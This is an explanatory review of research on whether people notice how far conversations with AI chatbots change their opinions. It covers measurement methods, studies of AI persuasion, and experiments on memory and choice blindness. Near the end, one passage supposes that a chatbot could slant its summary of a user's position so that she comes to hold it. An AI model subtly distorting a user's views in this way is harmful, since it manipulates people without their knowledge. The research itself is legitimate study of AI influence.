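# Do people know when an AI has changed their mind? Felt and actual belief change after conversations with AI

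## What is the gap between felt and actual belief change, and how is it measured?

A woman talks with an AI chatbot for ten minutes about whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. When a researcher asks afterwards whether the conversation changed her opinion, she says it did not. She may be right, or her opinion may have shifted without her noticing, or she may have noticed a shift and misjudged its size. Psychologists were studying such misjudgements decades before chatbots existed, using written texts and conversations between people. The question matters more in practice now that people ask AI systems about politics, health and money, because experiments show that a short conversation with one can shift opinions.

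Checking her answer takes more than one rating. Suppose she rates her support for the charge from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Her *initial view* is the rating she gives before the conversation, which the researcher records at the time. Her *current view* is the rating she gives afterwards. Her *recalled view* is her reply when the researcher then asks what her first rating was. *Measured change* is the current view minus the initial view. *Felt change* is how far she thinks her view moved. The researcher can ask her this directly or infer it by subtracting the recalled view from the current view. "View" covers both beliefs about facts (the charge would cut traffic) and attitudes (the charge is a good idea), since the arithmetic is the same for both.

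### A worked example

Say that her initial view was 40, her current view is 55, and she recalls having started at 52. These numbers are invented. They give:

- measured change: 55 − 40 = 15
- felt change, inferred from recall: 55 − 52 = 3
- pull on her memory: (52 − 40) / (55 − 40) = 12/15 = 0.8

She moved 15 points and thinks she moved 3. The last figure, the pull, measures how far her memory of her starting opinion has shifted towards her present one. It is 0 if she remembers her starting opinion perfectly and 1 if she believes she has always thought what she thinks now. The pull can also be negative. If she had recalled a 34, her felt change would be 21 points and the pull −0.4, and she would be overestimating how much she had moved.

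Subtracting felt change from measured change gives (55 − 40) − (55 − 52). The current view cancels, leaving the recalled view minus the initial view, which is 12 points. So when a researcher infers felt change from recall, the gap between felt and measured change is entirely an error of memory. Asking her directly whether she changed her mind can reveal other kinds of error. She might remember the 40 and still say that the conversation made no difference, because she does not count a drift from mild opposition to mild support as changing her mind.

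Some of her 15-point change may have causes other than the conversation. She may have thought about the question for longer, or read the four-item questionnaire more carefully the second time. To account for this, researchers randomly assign people to the conversation or to a control group, whose members have no conversation or talk about something unrelated. The *effect of the conversation* is the difference between the two groups' average current views. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the conversation group ends at 55 and the control group at 44, the effect is 11 points. Because assignment is random, the control group's 44 is a fair estimate of where the conversation group would have ended up without the chatbot.

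When she says the conversation made no difference, she is making a claim about cause, which should be checked against the conversation's actual effect. Her memory of her earlier view should be checked against her initial rating. If her rating would have risen by 4 points without the conversation, perfect memory would lead her to report a change of 15 points, while perfect understanding of the chatbot's influence would lead her to attribute only 11 to it. A study that checks either answer against the wrong standard will find a gap even in people who make no mistake. Giving an initial rating may also affect the result, since people who have written down a number may answer differently later. A test of whether this inflates measured change is discussed with the research on warnings.

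### Why one person's change is hard to measure

If she had rated the charge twice in one afternoon with nothing in between, she would probably have given two different numbers. Suppose each rating equals her true opinion at that moment plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two ratings in three fall within 8 points of her true opinion. The variances of independent errors add, so the error in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²) = √128, or about 11.3 points.

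By that standard, a measured change of 15 points is modest. If the errors are normally distributed, someone whose opinion had not changed at all would still show a change of at least 15 points in either direction more than 18% of the time. The 95% range for the woman's true change runs from about −7 to 37 points. Two ratings are not enough to show that she is wrong.

A group's average change can be measured more precisely than one person's change, because independent errors largely cancel in an average. With 400 people in each group, rating error adds only 11.3/√400 ≈ 0.57 points of uncertainty to each group's average change, and about 0.8 to the difference between the groups. Real differences in how people respond to a conversation increase this uncertainty somewhat, but an 11-point effect would still be easy to detect. Claims that people in general underestimate or overestimate their change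 are therefore more reliable than the same claim about any one person.

Noise can also make people seem unaware that they were influenced. In a control group of 400 people whose opinions had not moved at all, about 74 would still show a shift of 15 points or more, and those who reported no change would be correct. In the conversation group, some of the people who shifted that much but reported no change will have been influenced without knowing it, but others may show a shift only because of noise. Researchers should therefore compare the number of such people in the conversation group with the number in the control group.

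Noise in the ratings also limits how strongly felt change can correlate with measured change. If true change varies between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, and everyone knows exactly how far they moved, the correlation would still be only about 0.73, so a correlation of 0.4 is not as strong a sign as it seems that people misjudge their own change. The figure for the pull on memory is even less reliable for individuals, because it divides by measured change. A person who moved by 2 points and misremembers by 6 gets a value of 3, which isn't meaningful. The figure makes sense for group averages or for people who moved a long way.

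Averaging cannot remove an error that most people share. If nearly everyone remembers their earlier view as closer to their current one than it was, or if many participants give the answer they think the researcher wants, a larger sample gives a more precise average with the same bias.

### Four ways of asking

Researchers have several ways of finding out what people believe about their own change, and each has its own standard of accuracy.

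| Method | What the researcher asks | What can serve as a check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change question | Did the conversation make you more or less supportive, or did it make no difference? | The direction of the effect | People may report their opinion in place of the change in it |
| Counterfactual question | How would you have answered if you had not had the conversation? | The ratings of the control group | People have to guess at a situation that never arose |
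| Recall of the initial view | What rating did you give before the conversation? | The recorded initial view | A correct memory is silent about the cause of any change |
| Ranking of sources | Which influenced you most: the chatbot, the news, your friends or your own experience? | The effect of each source, if researchers vary them separately | The answer gives an order and no amounts |

Recall is the only method in which each person's response can be checked against a correct answer specific to that person, which is why Wolfe and Williams relied on it to study readers of one-sided texts. The change question is the quickest method and pollsters use it often, but it also has the best-documented fault.

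Before Alabama's special election for the US Senate in 2017, the polling firm JMC Analytics asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 29 per cent chose "more likely". It is hard to believe that the allegations attracted so many voters. Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that these voters more likely supported Moore anyway and used the question to say so. Survey researchers call this response substitution, which means that people answer a different question from the one they were asked. A diner who liked the service but hated the food, for example, may rate the service as terrible because nobody asked about the food.

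If that is what happens, people who have already had a chance to state their opinion should claim less change. Graham and Coppock tested this by giving Americans a piece of political information and a change question. Half of them first rated their support for the politician or policy, which lowered the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. According to the article's later *Errata*, the drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, though the last two figures are imprecise. The distortion can be large, as the answers about the 2017 tax cuts show. After reading a list of the law's provisions, 70 per cent of Republicans who had not first rated their support said the information made them more supportive, compared with 30 per cent of those who had. The groups were small, with 37 and 47 people, but the accompanying experiment found that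 the list had little effect on members of either party.

Graham and Coppock propose replacing the change question with a counterfactual question. They explain it using potential outcomes, a standard notation for cause and effect in the social sciences. Let Y(1) be the attitude a person would express with the information and Y(0) the attitude she would express without it. The effect on her is τ = Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe both attitudes, since a person either has the information or does not. To answer a change question, a respondent has to report the sign of τ directly, which means working out her attitude, imagining the alternative and comparing the two. With the counterfactual question, she first states Y(1) and then guesses Y(0), and the researcher does the subtraction. The result equals τ only if her guess is right.

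Graham and Coppock tested how accurate these guesses are in an experiment. One group read a short description of a politician that included the information under test, and another read the same description without it. Both groups rated their support for the politician, and the difference between their averages gave an unbiased estimate of the information's effect. Then those who had read the information said how they would have answered without it, while the others read it and answered again.

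One of these descriptions concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked a change question, 87 per cent of Democrats said that the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57 per cent of Republicans said that it made no difference. But in the experiment, the accusation cut Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 points, as they had little support to withdraw. Even when asked the better, counterfactual question, Democrats reported a 0.49-point drop that had not happened, and Republicans reported a 1.07-point drop, about half the actual one. Self-reports can therefore overstate change as well as understate it.

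Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change question gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons and the counterfactual question in 3. The original article stated that neither estimate differed clearly from zero in those three cases. The *Errata* correct this to two cases, because the reported change of −0.49 in the Cornish case among Democrats was clearly below zero. The correction does not change the overall conclusion.

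The score of 12 to 3 somewhat overstates the counterfactual question's advantage. When an effect is close to zero, its sign is partly due to chance, and 12 wrong out of 20 is roughly what chance would produce. The counterfactual estimate also reuses the ratings from the experiment. With groups of equal size, it is the average of the experimental effect and the difference between the two sets of guesses, so some agreement with the experiment is guaranteed. Even so, the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock acknowledge this and recommend reading the answers as a record of what people believe about the causes of their attitudes.

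That is a limitation for a pollster who wants to know what a scandal did to a candidate, but it is close to ideal for research on felt change, which compares what people believe about the causes of their attitudes with the facts. In practice, it is better to ask for the current view before asking about change, and studies that rely on a lone change question should be treated with caution. Partisan cheering persists. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats after Donald Trump's federal indictment over classified documents. Asked directly how the event had affected them, Republicans said it had increased their support for him and Democrats said the opposite.

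It is less certain how much of this applies to conversations with a chatbot. Most of Graham and Coppock's examples involve politicians or party policies, where people have a side to defend, and independents showed little sign of response substitution. A question about a congestion charge may therefore provoke less of it. But response substitution can also hide change. Someone who says that the chatbot made no difference may mean that she is still lukewarm about the charge, which is true whether her support is at 40 or 55. The counterfactual question is also probably harder to answer after a conversation, because setting aside ten minutes of claims, replies and her own second thoughts takes much more imagination than setting aside one allegation.

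### How far conversations with AI move people

The largest body of evidence on actual belief change comes from Britain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on their issue from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in writing. Those in the main condition then talked with a model that had been instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

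Averaging ratings of three statements reduces the noise described above. If the errors in the three ratings are independent and each has a standard deviation of 8 points, the error in a person's measured change falls from 11.3 points to about 6.5. The researchers defined the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who did not, so it doesn't depend on what participants believed about their own change. Between 2 and 4 per cent of participants dropped out after assignment. The main results held when the researchers used those people's initial ratings as their final ones, which assumes their opinions had not changed.

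The effects were large by the standards of political persuasion. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points on average, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. The invented effect of 11 in the worked example is therefore realistic. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the combinations of model, instructions and training that they predicted would be most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed with the position.

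Talking made a difference beyond the arguments themselves. In two of the experiments some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model and had no conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report the following effects in the accepted manuscript of the paper, which appeared in *Science*:

| Model | Effect of the static message | Extra effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points |
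| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points |

A month later, the team followed up with participants who had talked with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42 per cent. At those rates, an effect of 9 points shrinks to between 3 and 4. A participant who says a month later that the conversation moved her only slightly may therefore be right by then, so researchers should compare her answer with a new rating of her belief rather than the one she gave on the day.

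These results come from paid survey participants and models instructed to persuade, so they do not establish how much an ordinary request for advice changes anyone's views. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through long, information-heavy political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. American evidence also shows that chatbots can persuade, but with smaller effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

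The models in the British experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer work gives no reason to think the effect has faded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it was limited to human writing speed and message length. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can present within a few minutes.

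## Can people recall what they believed before?

People who have changed their minds tend to remember their initial view as closer to their current view than it was. In the experiments with the clearest measurements, the average recalled view had shifted well over half as far as the average opinion had. People seem to remember which side they were on better than how strongly they held their view.

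### The first experiments

In 1970 the psychologists Bem and McConnell published an experiment on forced compliance, in which researchers get people to argue for a position they do not hold. This tends to shift people's attitudes towards that position, and psychologists disagreed about why. One explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their words contradict their beliefs, which they relieve by changing the beliefs. Bem's self-perception theory held that people infer what they think partly from what they say and do, much as an onlooker would. People who infer their attitude from their latest behaviour have no contradiction to notice, so their old and new attitudes should seem the same to them. When Bem and McConnell asked people to recall their initial attitudes, the recalled attitudes correlated highly with the final ones.

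Critics argued in 1975, with supporting data, that the order of Bem and McConnell's questions had pressured people to give consistent answers. Someone who has just told a researcher what she thinks may be reluctant to say that she used to think otherwise. The earlier view she reported would then match her current one even if her memory was good.

A high correlation between recalled and current views is also weak evidence that people misremember. People who start out strongly in favour of something mostly remain more favourable than others, even after everyone's views have changed, so a perfectly accurate memory of the initial view would still correlate with the current one. A better test is whether the recalled view is closer to the current view or to the recorded initial one.

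In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including bussing, which meant transporting children to schools in other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. According to the blog article *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students returned a couple of weeks later, and each joined a small group of students who shared their opinion. Each group also included a confederate, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. Wolfe and Williams (2018) report in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* that the students tended to move towards the confederate's position, and that the attitudes they recalled were more similar to their current attitudes than to their actual initial ones.

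This experiment is the closest of the older ones to a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, because the students could reply to someone who was trying to change their minds. But their classmates were also listening, which may have given them more reason to appear consistent.

Forgetting an earlier view may even help people to change it. Forced-compliance studies had produced conflicting results on whether people still change their attitude when researchers remind them of their initial one. Laird's *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm* describes an experiment with 45 undergraduates. Students changed their attitude if they were reminded of the old one after deciding what they now thought, but not if they were reminded earlier. The sample is too small to show that an early reminder prevents change, but the result suggests that remembering an old opinion before settling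 on a current one can help someone keep it.

### Beliefs about spanking

Wolfe and Williams carried out the most detailed of these tests. They chose spanking as the topic because they expected undergraduates to disagree about it, to know little of the research and to have no children, all of which should make their beliefs easier to change. As part of an online survey at the start of a semester, students at a large university in the American Midwest rated how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. The first experiment took place 7 to 11 weeks after the survey, with 128 participants, and the second took place 6 to 10 weeks after it, with 117.

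Each student read one of two texts of about 1,900 words. One argued that spanking makes children more compliant, that studies finding harm had flawed methods and that Sweden's ban on spanking had bad effects. The other described long-term harms, called the evidence for short-term benefits inconclusive and disputed the claims about Sweden. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so about half the students read one that opposed their belief, and they told everyone that the text would present one side. In the first experiment, students read the text sentence by sentence on a screen. In the second, they had a paper copy and could underline it or take notes, as they would when studying for an exam.

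After comprehension and memory tests, the students rated their belief again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter collected the sheet and gave them another, on which they were to circle the answer they had given at the beginning of the semester. In the averages below, Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings, so that for every student a higher number means a weaker belief in their initial position. The measured and felt changes are differences between these averages.

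| Experiment and text | Initial view | Current view | Recalled view | Measured change | Felt change, from recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| First, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Second, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read an opposing text moved by almost 1.8 points, but their recalled views implied a move of less than half a point. The pull on memory was about 0.75 in both experiments.

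Some of that figure comes from how the researchers selected the students. All of them had given fairly extreme answers in the first survey, and such answers are partly due to chance. A student whose belief is usually a 3 might have marked a 2 that day. If she later answered 3 and recalled having answered 3 before, she would appear to have changed her mind and misremembered her initial view, though neither her belief nor her idea of it had changed. This probably explains why even students who read a supporting text became slightly more moderate.

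Comparing the two groups of readers removes much of this problem. In the first experiment, the beliefs of students who read an opposing text moved 1.37 points further than those of the other students, and their recall was off by 0.93 points more, which gives a pull of 0.68. In the second, the differences were 1.42 and 0.88 points, a pull of 0.62. The opposing text therefore shifted students' memories of their initial view about two-thirds as far as it shifted their beliefs.

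Wolfe and Williams also asked whether the text distorted memory directly or by changing the belief. They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, here belief change, and a direct part that does not. The part that ran through belief change was 0.94 points in the first experiment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.43) and 0.87 points in the second (0.48 to 1.42). The direct effect was close to zero in both, so on this analysis, reading an opposing text made students' memory worse only to the extent that it changed their minds.

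That conclusion is plausible, but the mediation analysis makes it look more certain than it is. Measured change is the current view minus the initial view, and recall error is the recalled view minus the same initial view, so any random error in the initial rating makes the two rise and fall together. The researchers also assigned the texts at random but could not assign belief change, so another trait, such as starting with only a vague opinion, might cause both a larger change and a poorer memory. The averages in the table do not depend on the mediation analysis and are the stronger evidence.

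The 1975 objection, that people feel pressure to agree with an earlier answer, is unlikely to explain the error here. The students did give their current view just before recalling their initial one, and taking away the first sheet would not have stopped them from remembering what they had written on it. But Wolfe and Williams report that in follow-up research they varied the order of the two questions, and this affected neither answer. When the recall question came first, participants had not yet stated a current view for their recalled one to match.

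The long delay is harder to rule out as an explanation. After six weeks or more, few people would remember marking a 2 on a scale in an online survey full of unrelated questions. Wolfe and Williams add that some students may not have had a settled belief about spanking until the survey asked for one, so they would have been trying to remember an answer they had made up on the spot. But ordinary forgetting would produce errors in all directions or guesses near the middle of the scale. It does not explain why recall was worse for students given an opposing text, who had waited as long as the others.

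### Working backwards from the present

Wolfe and Williams suggest two explanations, which could both be true. When students tried to recall their initial view, the text and their reaction to it may have been the easiest things to bring to mind. Alternatively, students may have done what the psychologist Ross proposed in 1989, when he argued that people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from their present one and estimating how much an attitude of that kind is likely to have changed.

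In the theory, a person's recalled view is C − A, where C is her current view and A is the amount of change she assumes. The woman in the worked example moved from 40 to 55. If she assumes that her opinions are stable, A is 0 and she recalls 55. If she expects ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot to have moved her up by 25 points, she recalls 30 and overestimates her change.

Real memories presumably combine some actual recollection with some reconstruction. Suppose that recollection of the initial view gets a weight of w and reconstruction a weight of 1 − w. If M is the measured change, the pull on memory works out as:

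(1 − w) × (1 − A/M)

A pull of 0.75, like that among the readers of opposing texts, could mean that memory takes people a quarter of the way back to their initial view and they assume no change (w = 0.25, A = 0), or that they remember nothing and assume a quarter of the true change (w = 0, A = M/4). Recall data from one experiment are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. A negative pull would be more informative, because it can arise only if the change people assume (A) is larger than the true change (M). If people relied on whatever came most easily to mind, their present view could only pull their memory towards itself. Ross's theory, by contrast, predicts that people who expect to have changed will exaggerate the change.

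*From Primary to Presidency* (Grady, Ditto and colleagues, 2023) cites 1987 work by McFarland and Ross that found people who expect a change are more willing to remember their past as different. It gives the example of someone who has just finished a self-improvement programme. This is some evidence that expectations shape recall, though people who remember their past as different may be right.

In studies of attitude polarisation, researchers can check such reports against earlier ratings. Participants read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and often report that their attitude has become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams point out that ratings taken before and after the reading tend not to show this change. Ross's theory would predict this mismatch if participants expected good arguments to strengthen their opinion. But the researchers asked people directly how they had changed,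 so response substitution could also explain the answers. Asking people to recall their earlier attitudes would separate the two explanations better.

### Voters in 2016

Grady and colleagues followed American voters through the 2016 presidential election, when many people came round to a candidate they had opposed in the primaries. In May, 602 people recruited online rated Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Ted Cruz from 0 (completely unfavourable) to 100 (completely favourable). Just before the election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and tried to repeat their answers from May. In January 2017, 329 gave new ratings and tried to repeat their pre-election ones.

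Democrats who had preferred another candidate in May warmed to Clinton by 8.5 points on average, from 42.05 to 50.55. They recalled their earlier rating as 46.92 on average, which implies a change of 3.6 points. The pull on memory was 0.57, a little below the figures for the spanking texts.

Across all four candidates, a person's current rating predicted the recalled rating better than the original one did. The standardised regression coefficients, which show how strongly each rating predicted recall with the other held constant, were 0.58 for the current rating and 0.37 for the original. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the current rating, because a person's mood or way of using the slider on the day of the survey would affect both the current and recalled ratings, but not the original, given five months earlier. The researchers also asked for current ratings first, so the 1975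 objection applies. They checked for this by testing whether the link between original and recalled ratings varied with the current rating, but that test would not detect the problem if everyone adjusted their recalled rating towards their current one to the same degree.

In January the researchers explained how present attitudes can distort memories of past ones and asked participants whether this might have affected their answers. Only 24 per cent of 326 people said it might have. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted replies as denials if they did not mention memory. The more confident people were in their memory of May, the more closely it matched their current attitude, so confidence did not indicate accuracy.

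Yet most of them remembered whom they had supported. Among Democrats, 90 per cent of those who had backed Clinton in May correctly recalled doing so, and 91 per cent of those who had not backed her correctly recalled that. Republicans did somewhat less well, with 13 per cent of Trump's early supporters wrongly recalling that they had preferred someone else and 25 per cent of the others wrongly recalling that they had preferred Trump. Supporting a candidate, unlike giving a rating of 42 out of 100, is a definite choice that people discuss with friends and may act on at the ballot box. Someone who argued against a congestion charge for years will probably remember opposing it, while someone with only a mild leaning has less to remember.

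### Answers that researchers secretly reversed

The voters and the people who read about spanking had weeks or months to forget their earlier views, whereas someone who has just talked with a chatbot may have stated her initial view only ten minutes before. Experiments on choice blindness test memory over that shorter interval. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. They asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Many people did not notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

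Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, applied the method to politics. At Lund University in Sweden, participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals on health care, education and the environment. One proposal was to return control of schools from local councils to the state. The software then secretly moved two of each participant's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter went over these and two unaltered answers with them. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The others also had to explain why they held that opinion. Participants could correct an answer by pressing a button on the screen, and the experimenter reminded them of this if they hesitated.

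People corrected 48.4 per cent of the altered answers in the first experiment (140 participants) and 50.4 per cent in the second (232 participants). About three in ten participants in each experiment corrected neither of their two altered answers. People were more likely to correct an altered answer if they had been confident of the original and, in the second experiment, if they did well on a short test of analytical reasoning. People who described themselves as politically engaged were no better at catching the alterations.

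Participants then rated the same proposals on paper within minutes and again about a week later. Strandberg and colleagues counted how many of these ratings fell on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer:

| Original answer | First experiment: minutes later | A week later | Second experiment: minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
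| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

People may accept an altered answer even if they remember their original one. They may think they misread the scale the first time, or they may not want to make a fuss. But politeness does not easily explain why more than 40 per cent of these answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the originals a week later.

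Comparing accepted with corrected alterations exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones is fair. That comparison shows a substantial effect for a procedure in which nobody argued for the other side. On a 100-point scale, the alteration shifted opinions by 12.8 points within minutes in the first experiment and by 12.1 in the second. A week later, the shifts were about 4.6 and 7.3 points.

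Strandberg and colleagues emphasise that explaining an altered answer made its effect more lasting. In their combined analysis of both experiments, the immediate shift for accepted alterations was about 30 points among people who had to give reasons and 20 among those who did not. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. This finding is less secure than the overall effect. Participants who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the accepted answers in the two groups may have differed from the start. When the researchers included all altered answers, corrected or not, the difference between the groups was only about 3 points and could have been due to chance.

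People in the spanking experiments misremembered their old beliefs after changing their minds, whereas here a false idea of what people had believed changed what they believed afterwards. The two errors could reinforce each other in a conversation. If a chatbot summarised a user's position as slightly more favourable than it was, and she didn't correct it, she might come to hold that position. These experiments make that plausible, although reversing a mark on a scale is a much cruder distortion than slanting a paraphrase.

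### Applying the results to chatbots

None of these experiments involved an AI system. The claim here that people misremember their initial view after talking with an AI is therefore an extrapolation from results on written texts, a group discussion, an election and a doctored survey.

Some differences should make recall easier after a chatbot conversation. The initial view is usually only minutes old. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, participants also explained it in writing before the conversation, which probably helps people remember it. A user who typed her opinion into the chat can scroll up and read it. The changes are also smaller, which leaves less room for error. A shift of 1.8 points on a nine-point scale is more than a fifth of the scale's length, about twice the effect of a typical persuasive chatbot in the British experiments.

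How much people think an AI changed their mind could depend as much on their expectations of AI as on their memory. If Ross is right, a user who thinks of a chatbot as a reference tool will assume her opinion stayed the same and underestimate how much it changed, while a user who has read that chatbots are highly persuasive may overestimate the change. Researchers could test this by telling people different things about how persuasive a chatbot is before they talk with it, then asking them to recall their initial view.

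The timing of the question would also affect the answer. If about 40 per cent of a 15-point change remains after a month, the woman who went from 40 to 55 will be back down to 46. If she were asked then what she used to think, she might again assume she has always held her present view and answer 46. She would be wrong by 6 points, whereas the same assumption on the day would have made her wrong by 15. Her recall would look much more accurate even though her memory had not improved.

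## Do people know how far a conversation with an AI moved them?

People probably do not know very well how far a conversation with an AI moved them, though researchers have rarely tested this directly. In an early experiment, people who had read a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma could not accurately say what they would have thought without it. Later experiments used real conversations, but most asked people something slightly different, such as whether they had learned anything or how persuasive the AI was. The average answers sometimes rise and fall with measured belief change and sometimes do not.

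### Advice on a trolley dilemma

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) describe an experiment they ran in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. They had asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer varied between attempts, so they could pick three answers in favour of the sacrifice and three against.

They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents, along with one of two versions of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is going to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. Each participant read a screenshot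 of a single question and answer and could not reply, so the experiment tested the effect of advice rather than dialogue. Participants said whether the sacrifice was right, and later whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

The advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. It had about the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

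Krügel and colleagues could check people's answers about what they would have thought without the advice because they had assigned the advice at random. To use invented figures, suppose that 45% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice. Random assignment means that this holds both for those who read advice in favour and for those who read advice against. Now suppose that the advice raises approval to 60% in the first group and lowers it to 30% in the second. If people knew how the advice had affected them, their counterfactual answers would put approval at 45% in both groups. Whatever the figures, accurate counterfactual answers cannot depend on which advice people read.

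In the experiment, people who had read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to say that they would have approved of it without the advice. This was true for both dilemmas and both supposed sources (p < 0.01 in each of the four comparisons).

Overall, 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone does not show that they were wrong. In the invented example, the advice need only have changed the minds of 15 people in every 100, so the other 85 could truthfully say it made no difference. Some participants must have been wrong, however, because the two groups' counterfactual answers still differed. Either too few people said the advice had influenced them, or some of those who said so were not the ones it had swayed.

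Although 80 per cent of participants thought they would have made the same judgement without the advice, only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the others. The difference between 80 and 67 per cent is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence, because someone who thinks the advice swayed a few of the others might reasonably answer differently about the group than about herself.

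A more serious problem is that the results come from only the 767 of 1,851 participants (41 per cent) who correctly answered two questions at the end about who had given the advice and what it had recommended. Excluding inattentive people makes sense, but using questions asked after the advice to do so can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who already favoured the sacrifice might be more likely to remember the advice as favouring it too. The people who correctly remembered advice in favour would then include too many who had approved from the start, and the two groups' counterfactual answers would differ even if everyone accurately reported what they would have thought without the advice. An analysis of all 1,851 participants would show how much this matters.

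The experiment also did not record people's initial views, so it can show that people in general failed to discount the advice, but not which individuals did. And a trolley dilemma is an unusual question, and many people have no settled opinion on it. Someone who has thought for years about whether drivers should pay to enter their city might find it easier to say what they would have thought without a chatbot.

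### Discussions of public policy

Many people say that a chatbot has changed their views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared opinion changes after conversations with AI systems to those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced information about an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The experiment had 4,088 American participants and six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants, chosen at random, talked with a model about one of 12 topics, such as tax reform or how chatbots should behave. The rest talked with one about travel. Everyone first rated several policy proposals from 0 to 10.

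The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44.0 per cent of those who had discussed American politics said the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal, as did 43.8 per cent of those who had discussed AI policy. Ignoring direction, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the AI proposals.

Part of the movement in these figures is noise, so they don't show that more than half of the participants failed to notice a change. Because the figures ignore the direction of movement, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If these ratings were as noisy as those in the congestion-charge example, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 1.13 points on this scale and an average size of 1.13 × √(2/π), or 0.90 points. People whose opinions had not changed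 would then show almost as much movement as the participants who discussed politics. Real ratings may be more consistent than this, in which case more of the movement is genuine.

Even if all the movement were genuine, the figures would not show whether people knew how much they had changed. The 56 per cent who reported no change may not have moved at all, in which case the other 44 per cent would only need to have moved by 2.1 points on average to produce the overall figure of 0.94. Or everyone may have moved by about a point, and nearly half noticed. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare each person's answer with the change in that person's ratings.

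The travel group provides evidence that some of the movement was real. Hewitt and colleagues found that average opinion changes after the policy conversations resembled those in the earlier deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for the AI ones), while changes in the travel group did not. But this result concerns the direction of average changes across the 65 proposals. To judge whether people noticed their own changes, it would be more useful to know how far individual ratings moved in the travel group, and how many of its members would also have said that the chatbot had changed their views on a proposal.

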